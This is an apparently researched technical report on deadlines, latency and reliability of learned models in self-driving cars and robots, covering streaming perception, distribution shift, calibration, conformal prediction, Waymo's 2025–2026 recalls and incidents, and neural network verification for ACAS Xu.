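At ten decisions a second, a system that meets its deadline 99% of the time misses it six times a minute. Most of those misses are harmless because nothing urgent is happening. But misses can be more likely when the situation is dangerous. In many designs, computation grows with the number of objects in view, so a crowded crossing is both more dangerous and slower to process.

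*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges driving models by their 95th percentile, the time within which 19 of 20 answers arrive. This is much better than using the mean, but still lenient for a hard deadline. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) gives $10^{-8}$ per hour as the failure rate that ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, associates with its strictest level. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if every late decision counted as a failure, only one in 3.6 trillion could be late. That is too strict, since a car usually survives one late decision, but it shows why nobody can establish a rate this low by timing decisions on test drives.

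For simple control software, engineers can work out an upper bound on running time from the longest path through the program. This is much harder when several programs share a processor. Detection, localisation and planning compete for the same memory and graphics chip, so the time each one takes depends on what the others are doing.

Tests by He and Shi on a small computer show the effect. With a standard messaging program, a laser scan took 0.69 milliseconds on average to reach one receiver and 1.59 milliseconds when there were ten. Their own method averaged 0.54 milliseconds with ten receivers, but its slowest delivery took almost 10 milliseconds. They report a much lower maximum after giving the transfer top priority on the processor, but that figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to the maximum they give for an easier test with a single receiver.

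One remedy Ranjbar and colleagues list is to reserve part of the graphics chip for safety-critical programs, but the reserved capacity sits idle much of the time. They also point out that designers can't analyse every scenario in advance, and that designing for the worst case is wasteful because it rarely occurs. They favour systems that adapt while running, although a learned component that does the adapting can itself be too slow.

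### Scoring a detector against the present

The usual tests of a detector, a network that finds objects in an image, compare its answer with the image it was given, however long the answer took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed comparing the answer with the state of the world at the moment someone needs it.

Their test plays a video at normal speed. At the time $t_i$ of each frame, it takes the most recent answer that the detector has finished and compares it with the true positions of objects in that frame:

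$$L_{\text{streaming}} = L\big(\{(y_i,\, \hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)})\}\big), \qquad \varphi(t) = \text{the latest answer finished before } t$$

Here $y_i$ is the true state of the world, $\hat{y}$ is the detector's output and $L$ is any ordinary measure of accuracy. The group used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects and draws boxes that fit them closely.

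On street videos with 30 frames a second, an accurate detector scored 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming test. It needed 0.7 seconds per image, so its boxes were about 21 frames out of date by the time they appeared. A fast detector finished before the next frame but scored only 6.0 in the streaming test, because it worked from a very small image. The best single detector was between the two in speed, taking 57 milliseconds per image and scoring 12.0.

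Li and colleagues then improved the score in several steps:

- They let the detector wait for a fresh frame when the current one was about to go stale, which raised the score to 13.0. If an image takes one and a half frame intervals to process, waiting half an interval makes the answer half an interval later but bases it on an image a whole interval newer.
- They estimated each object's motion from successive boxes and moved the boxes forward to the present, which brought the score to 16.7. With this correction a slower, more accurate detector became worthwhile, and the score reached 17.8.
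- They simulated an unlimited number of graphics chips, which gave 20.3. Extra chips allow the system to process more frames, but each answer still takes as long as before.

The scoring counts a box that lags behind a vehicle as wrong, even though it still shows that a vehicle is there, so a score of 6.2 doesn't mean that a car would fail to notice most of the traffic. The timings also come from a 2020 test on a consumer graphics card. According to *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), the task becomes much easier once a detector finishes within one frame, because it then only has to predict the next one. But *DaDe* (2022) notes that a detector built to predict exactly one frame ahead can fail when processing takes longer than that, so its accuracy depends on the worst-case delay. Forecasts of this kind also don't help with a pedestrian who has not yet come into view.

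### Ways to save time, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give the network less to compute, but this can make it less accurate. Li and colleagues' fast detector scored 18.1 on large objects and 0.0 on small ones, while the slow detector had scored 17.0 on small objects in the ordinary test. In a street scene, small objects are often distant ones, which a fast-moving car needs to notice early.

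Huang and colleagues found that, at the same number of pixels, cropping an image's edges changed the planned path 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering its resolution. This favours lowering the resolution, but the measure is an average over many frames, so it could easily hide the rare frame in which a small distant figure should have changed the plan.

Engineers can also store the network's weights at lower precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. The chip then moves less data and can often calculate faster, but this introduces rounding errors, whose effects need testing on rare cases as well as common ones. A network with early exits has extra outputs at intermediate layers and stops at the first one whose confidence score is high enough. This lowers the average time but not the worst case, since a difficult image still goes through every layer. Using a timer to force the exit limits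 the worst-case time, but the answers are then roughest for the most difficult images.

Another approach pairs a large, slow model with a small, fast one. In the driving simulations of *Beyond Planning* (2026), perception took about 16 milliseconds per cycle, while a fast path that updated the commands took less than 0.5 milliseconds. The researchers then reduced perception to five updates a second. When the car held each command until the next update, it drove far worse. When the fast path adjusted the commands between updates, the driving score hardly changed.

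Huang and colleagues explain that a held command takes no account of how the car has moved since the system issued it, while a controller that follows the last plan can keep correcting the car's position. If that controller reliably shrinks its errors, the loss is at most proportional to how much the right plan changes during the delay. On a clear road, the right plan changes very little in a fifth of a second. When someone steps into the road, it changes completely, but the fast controller keeps accurately following the old path, which now has a person in it. Two-speed designs therefore handle disturbances to the car itself much better than surprises on the road.

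Robots that run very large models usually rely on action chunks because the models can't compute each command in time. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a robot model with 3 billion parameters that needed 46 milliseconds to process its input before it began to generate any action. The robot needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. Making the model more efficient can't reduce the time below that of a single pass through the network.

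If the robot finishes one chunk before it has computed the next, it has to pause. If it computes the next chunk while it moves, the two may not fit together. For example, the old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, so switching halfway causes a violent jerk. Averaging the two chunks could send the arm into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, starts computing a new chunk before the old one ends and makes the new chunk continue the old one. In their tests on real robots, a chunk had 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, and computing one took about as long as six actions. The robot would carry out six actions from the old chunk in that time, so the method fixed the first six actions of the new chunk to match them. It pulled the next actions towards the old chunk, more weakly the further ahead they lay, and left the last ones free. The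 model generates a chunk by gradually turning random numbers into actions, and the method steers every step of that process, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph.

Researchers compared the method with others in 480 trials with a two-armed robot on tasks such as folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. With the method, adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot's progress. When the robot instead paused between chunks, it got steadily slower as the delay grew, and averaging the chunks shook the arms so much that it triggered a protective stop.

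This result is impressive for smoothness, but it doesn't make the robot quick to react. The extra steering raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. More importantly, the robot started from a new observation only every 25 actions, or half a second, and then needed about 0.12 seconds to compute. If something happened just after an observation, the robot could take roughly 0.6 seconds to respond. *πR²* (2026) criticises chunking in fast-changing tasks for the same reason.

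### Large driving models against the clock

Car developers now face the same problem with vision-language-action models, large networks that take in images and text and produce a driving plan. Some of these models first generate their reasoning as text. They produce it one fragment at a time, and each fragment requires another pass through part of the network, so longer reasoning takes more time. These models therefore lose one advantage of a simple policy network, whose computing time is nearly the same for every input.

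Huang and colleagues timed current models on a workstation graphics card and compared their scores on recorded city driving. DiffusionDrive, a model without a language component, took 85 milliseconds and scored 88.1 out of 100. ReCogDrive, a vision-language-action model, took 513 milliseconds and scored 90.4. Curious-VLA, another such model, took more than four seconds and scored 89.8. A model that predicts video scored highest, at 91.2, and took 947 milliseconds. The slower models scored at most 3.1 points higher than DiffusionDrive, on a test that doesn't penalize slowness.

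In a simulator that enforced a deadline, the driving model SimLingo collided on 80 to 90% of routes when the deadline was shorter than its latency. The researchers then tested several models on a full-size vehicle. The two with the highest scores were too slow, and neither completed a trip. The model they selected instead passed four of five test trips, which is encouraging for a research vehicle but far below what a taxi would need. They argue that further training can't fix late decisions. A model can learn to predict what will happen during the delay, but it still acts on old observations.

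But better hardware and design can help a lot. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's reasoning model for driving took 99 milliseconds on a recent high-end chip, against a typical requirement of 100, and drove a test car through city traffic. Huang and colleagues measured 959 milliseconds for a later model in the series on a different chip, so a model's latency means little without knowing the hardware. The 99 milliseconds also covers only inference, and even if it were the worst case, one millisecond would be an uncomfortable margin. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the written reasoning as the main bottleneck, followed by generating the actions.

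### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is based on video, the girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the street between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

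Waymo says its car braked to under 6 mph before contact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). In the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have made contact at about 14 mph. If both brake at 7 m/s², the car would have started braking about 0.3 seconds before the human. That is a plausible and valuable advantage for a computer, but it rests on Waymo's own estimate.

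The comparison also assumes that the human driver starts at the same speed. When a car brakes, the square of its speed falls in proportion to the distance it travels. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduced that square by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, which is more than the $15^2 = 225$ needed to stop from 15 mph. This calculation is rough because it assumes constant braking and uses rounded speeds, but it suggests that a car doing 15 mph that reacted just as fast and braked just as hard could have stopped before the point of impact.

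The speed limit there was 25 mph, so the car was well below it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include the car's speed inside that zone. Many human drivers would have been going faster. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have been going slower.

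The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, whether they obey posted speed limits and how the company responded after the impact.

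Neither agency has announced a conclusion, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a separate query about Waymo's cars and school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but did not say it had closed.

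## When the situation differs from the training data

In the school-bus cases, the fault that NHTSA is asking about could make a car slow or stop for a bus in good time and then drive past it while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The problem was a wrong decision rather than a late one, and a learned model is most likely to make wrong decisions in situations that its training data did not cover.

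Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training situations and those it meets in use. Write $x$ for an input, such as a camera image, and $y$ for the right answer to it. The training data follow some joint distribution $p(x,y)$, which can change in several ways:

- In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but each input keeps its right answer. A network trained in Phoenix meets snow, for example. A pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian, but the image looks different.
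- In label shift, the answers change in frequency. If a hospital moves a sepsis model from intensive care to an ordinary ward, where far fewer patients have sepsis, a larger share of its alarms will be false.
- In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a new right answer. Most American cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign allows it.
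- A new class is something that none of the training labels describes, such as a boat that has fallen off its trailer.

The drift that Ross and Bagnell analysed is a covariate shift that the policy itself causes. More varied training images help with covariate shift, and engineers can correct for label shift if they know the new label frequencies. Concept shift is harder to deal with, because if the inputs look exactly as they did before, a detector that examines only the inputs cannot detect the change.

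### Why confidence stays high

One might hope that a network would at least report low confidence on a strange input. Often it doesn't, because of how it calculates confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one score $z_i$ for each class it knows, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and an image of a horse produces scores of 6, 2 and 1. The network gives "car" a probability of 98%. The three probabilities have to add up to 1, so "none of these" isn't a possible answer, and the 98% means only that "car" scored much higher than the other two. Engineers can add a class called "other", but then they need training examples of everything else that might appear in an image.

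Moving further from the training data can make this worse. If all three scores double, the probability of "car" rises to 99.96%. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that for a very common type of network, scaling up almost any input eventually pushes the confidence towards 100%. Cameras have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly describe driving, but it shows that nothing in the design makes confidence fall as inputs get further from the training data.

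Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

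These invented figures describe a detector that gives 1,000 answers in clear weather and 1,000 in fog, with the same stated confidence in both.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right in clear weather | Right in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 (90%) | 450 (75%) |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 165 (55%) |
| 60% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 40 (40%) |

In clear weather, the error is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.065$. In fog, it is 0.215. The detector's output doesn't show this difference, because calculating the error requires knowing the right answers.

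*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that deep networks of the time were often badly overconfident even on familiar kinds of images. It also found a quick remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data. On a test with 100 image classes, this cut one network's calibration error from about 17% to about 1%. But the number is fitted to the held-out data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that good calibration on clean images did not carry over to images corrupted with increasing amounts of blur, noise and similar faults.

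A model with a low overall calibration error can still be badly calibrated in rare situations. Suppose 1% of a car's decisions involve school buses, and its model is 95% confident in these but right only half the time. These decisions add at most $0.01 \times 0.45 = 0.0045$ to the overall calibration error, which is too little to notice.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because confidence alone is unreliable, researchers have built separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest still use the classifier's scores. Some flag any input whose top probability is below a threshold, and others combine the raw scores before softmax discards their overall size.

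Other detectors measure distance in feature space. Every input produces a list of numbers $h(x)$ in one of the network's last layers, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together there. Engineers record the average $\mu_c$ of each training class $c$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the examples around these averages. For a new input, the detector calculates

$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)}$$

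which is the distance to the nearest class, counted in units of the normal spread. A large value raises an alarm.

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to be similar where training data were plentiful and to differ elsewhere, because nothing in training made them match there. In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles kept their calibration best as the images got worse, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one, which is a serious drawback for a car that must decide in a fraction of a second.

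Such detectors work well on obviously strange inputs. The usual score is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. On the large photograph test in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), one of the better methods scored about 96% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training classes, such as close-ups of textures, but about 78% when the images showed new classes that resembled the training classes. No method was best on every test.

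A detector that scores well can still raise too many false alarms for a car. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. At ten decisions a second, the other 5% would produce an alarm every two seconds on average on an ordinary road. A stricter threshold for alarms makes driving possible, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which is that a classifier's features and uncertainty don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane happens to produce strongly dog-like values for those features, the network will confidently classify it as a dog. A blurred photograph of a cat, meanwhile, can make the network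 uncertain even though cats are familiar. They argue that larger models and more data don't solve the problem. Their objection seems right for detectors built only from a classifier's own features, and it helps explain why new classes that resemble old ones are so hard to detect.

The objection matters a lot on the road, where many dangerous scenes contain only familiar things. Traffic cones, painted lanes and parked lorries all appear in the training data thousands of times. When they are arranged in a particular way, they mean that the lane is closed and people are working in it, but a detector that measures how unusual the image looks may not flag the scene.

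A detector is useful only if the rest of the system responds properly. Waymo recalled its fleet in May 2026 over flooded roads. The company's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes cars that, on faster roads, would detect possibly impassable water and slow down but might not stop.

People can also create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image, or markings on a real object, can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence, even when a human sees nothing important. Training on altered examples helps a network resist similar changes but protects it much less against new kinds. An attacker who knows that a system uses a detector for such inputs can try to fool the detector too.

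### Predictions with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction that is wide enough to include the correct answer a chosen share of the time, rather than deciding whether the input is familiar.

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers take 99 examples that played no part in training and measure how far off each prediction was. To be right 90% of the time, so that the permitted error rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, they sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. If that is 0.8 metres, the system draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new prediction. In general, with $n$ examples, they take the error at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and the resulting set $C(x)$ satisfies

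$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If the new example is no different in kind from the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The example falls within the circle if its error takes one of the first 90 places. This proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so it also holds for an inaccurate network, although the circle would then be very large.

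The guarantee is an average over all situations. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the circle could contain adults 94% of the time and children only 54% of the time, and the average would still be 90%.

The proof also requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the examples, old and new, would not change their joint probability. Driving violates this because the weather changes and because successive frames show the same pedestrian, so one large error makes another likely. The closed loop also violates it, because the car uses the circle to decide how to drive. If the circle is small, the car passes closer, and the pedestrian may jump back in a way that nobody did in the 99 examples. A margin measured under one policy therefore may not hold under another, or even under the same policy once it starts using the margin.

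Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption and let the margin adjust itself. After each prediction, the system checks whether the truth fell inside the set, and updates its working error rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the system adapts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next circle. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005, which narrows the circle slightly, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

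Adding up all the updates over $T$ steps gives a guarantee that holds however the world changes:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

The bound holds because $\alpha_t$ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss, and when it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction must miss. If $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, the right-hand side after 600 steps is about 0.03, so between roughly 7% and 13% of the predictions miss.

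But this does not control which ones. A useless system could even meet the target by answering "anywhere" nine times out of ten and "nowhere" the tenth time. Suppose the car drives along a quiet street for nine seconds and gets 90 predictions in a row right. By then $\alpha_t$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.55, and the circles have shrunk a lot. If someone now behaves unpredictably, the system can miss 13 times in a row before the set becomes large enough to guarantee a hit. At ten predictions a second, that is 1.3 seconds, longer than the time available for braking in the earlier examples. A larger $\gamma$ shortens the run of misses but makes the margins fluctuate more.

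The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. A car's sensors can record where a pedestrian went a second later, but a hospital may not know for hours whether a patient had sepsis. And the method can't widen a margin around a pedestrian the system never detected. It is attractive for handling slow changes with prompt feedback, such as sensors gradually getting dirty, but much weaker against the sudden, rare events that cause most of the worry about driverless cars.

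### Stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to find out exactly what went wrong. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, a news report described a driverless Waymo in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus but then drove on. NHTSA later wrote in a letter to the company that the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October.

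Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

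The old features worked acceptably until another part of the software began giving them different predictions. This is also a distribution shift, but it arose inside the car rather than on the street. Waymo doesn't specify in the filing which of these parts are neural networks, and a program made entirely of hand-written rules could have failed in a similar way. A change that improves predictions on average can cause a bad decision several steps later, in a situation the engineers weren't thinking about.

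Waymo decided on 30 October to release a repair ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The repair stopped cars from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying stopped for its signals. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. It filed the recall of 3,067 driving systems on 10 December, when every car already had the new software, and reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions from the fault.

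The school district of Austin, Texas, told Waymo in a letter that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after the company wrote on 5 November that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). In one of those five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

These five are weaker evidence against the repair than they may seem, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. But the district had reported a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving there while children were getting on and off buses, and said the company refused. Waymo pointed to its overall safety record, claiming twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than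 human drivers.

The repair was clearly still insufficient on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, then passed it after a remote assistant wrongly told the car that this was not a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. Waymo's comparison with human drivers may therefore be accurate, but human drivers are a very low standard for stopping at school buses.

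Some signs suggest that Waymo had more than one problem and at first repaired only the one it had identified. The recall filing attributes 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had counted 20 by the start of December, so at least eight must have had another cause or been missing from Waymo's tally. The car's question in January was about recognising the bus and its signals, not about whether it was blocking anyone. When violations continued, Waymo told The Independent that it was working with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, which it would have had little reason to do if recognition had been reliable. The November release also contained other improvements around school buses, so Waymo's engineers probably suspected this too.

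NHTSA's November 2026 query covers 2,895 vehicles and concerns whether the repair was adequate. The agency said "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. The lack of citations may reflect better driving, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The query was still open on 20 November.

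### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. These closures were planned, so in principle the cars could have had them on their maps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures.

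On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026) that during a ride that month his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in pursuit, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die.

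According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cause was that the system wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the car didn't recognise the zone, better detection might help. If it recognised the zone but entered anyway to avoid another hazard, the fault lay in how it weighed the two dangers, and even a perfect detector would not have prevented it. The school-bus fault was also one of priorities, since the car moved to clear a path when it should have stayed where it was.

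Waymo addressed both possibilities. The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight against other hazards and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 systems. It resumed freeway driving from 25 June and finished updating the fleet four days later. In a statement reported by Quartz (2026), Waymo stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had told the regulators itself.

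The repair lasted a little over four months. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles used its power to restrict a permit to bar the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Explaining the ban, a department spokesman said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

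Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. It said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo says its cars may enter in unusual circumstances. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this recall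 on 6 November. The company told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology.

California will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. That condition is sensible because it covers each type of situation, rather than only the latest incident. Engineers can easily test a repair against recordings of the incidents that prompted it, and the repaired system will probably pass. But passing on seven recorded incidents is weak evidence that the system will handle the next construction zone, because work crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many different ways. In November, a repair that was supposed to cover all freeway construction zones evidently did not cover the one near Burlingame.

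### The same mistake in many cars

The construction-zone incidents came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Waymo's cars run nearly identical software, so if one misreads a closure, the car behind it is likely to misread it too. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but their eyesight, habits and experience differ, so one driver's mistake is little help in predicting what the next driver will do.

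Suppose 100 cars pass a closure and each has a 1% chance of entering it. If their errors are independent, one car enters on average, and seven or more enter at only about one closure in 14,000. If all 100 respond identically, no cars enter at 99 closures out of 100, and all of them enter at the remaining one. The average is the same in both cases, so a count of errors per mile can't distinguish them, even though in the second case the workers at one closure face all 100 cars. A real fleet falls between the two cases because the light, the traffic and the position of each car vary.

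Because the cars all run the same software, a thousand of them are not a thousand independent tests of it. They also can't check one another as the networks in an ensemble can, since an ensemble is useful only where its networks disagree. Faulty updates spread through the fleet as quickly as sound ones, and the August 2025 update introduced the school-bus fault to every car within weeks.

Shared software also has a large advantage, because a company can correct a fault across its whole fleet quickly. Once Waymo had a repair for that fault, it installed it in more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. Waymo can also stop the whole fleet from using freeways within a day, as it did in May. How much harm this prevents depends on how soon someone notices the first mistake. On 18 May, seven cars had entered closed lanes before Waymo imposed the restriction.

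## Proofs, monitors and backup controllers

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range, including those that tests on recorded incidents miss. Researchers have proved useful properties of small networks, most famously a set of networks that tells one aircraft how to avoid another. They can't yet do this for the large networks that drive cars, so engineers surround those with simpler components that can overrule them.

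### Proof by cases

These proofs rely on how a common type of neuron, the ReLU, works. It adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs the sum; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For any given choice of which neurons are on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so standard methods for linear inequalities can analyse it exactly.

For example, take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and the output

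$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose the output must never exceed 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. There are four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs that produce this case | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | $x$ above 0 | $x$, at most 1 |
| off | on | $x$ below 0 | $-x$, at most 1 |
| off | off | $x = 0$ | 0 |
| on | on | none | – |

The property holds in every case, so it holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. In practice, a verification program searches for a violation by adding the requirement $y > 1$ to each case and looking for an input that meets all the conditions. Any input it finds is one on which the network fails, and if no such input exists in any case, the search has proved the property.

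With $n$ neurons there are up to $2^n$ cases. For 300 neurons that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a program has to rule out most of them without checking each one. Many current tools calculate rough bounds first. In the example, each neuron outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the input range at zero. On each half one neuron is always off, so the bound drops to 1.

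*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off the splitting for as long as possible. The program starts by setting every value in the network to zero, lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. To check whether a two-neuron network like the one above can output at least 0.5, it raises the output to 0.5, works backwards to an input of 0.5 and finishes without splitting either neuron. In the main experiments, it split a neuron into its on and off cases only after five repairs of that neuron had not resolved the problem. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

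### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table, and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

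Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also gives answers for all the situations that lie between the simulated ones, and one of those answers could be wrong. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties and checked them with Reluplex. These are seven of them:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
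| Similar to the above | "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | never "clear of conflict" | both proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "strong right" | proved for the one network tested |
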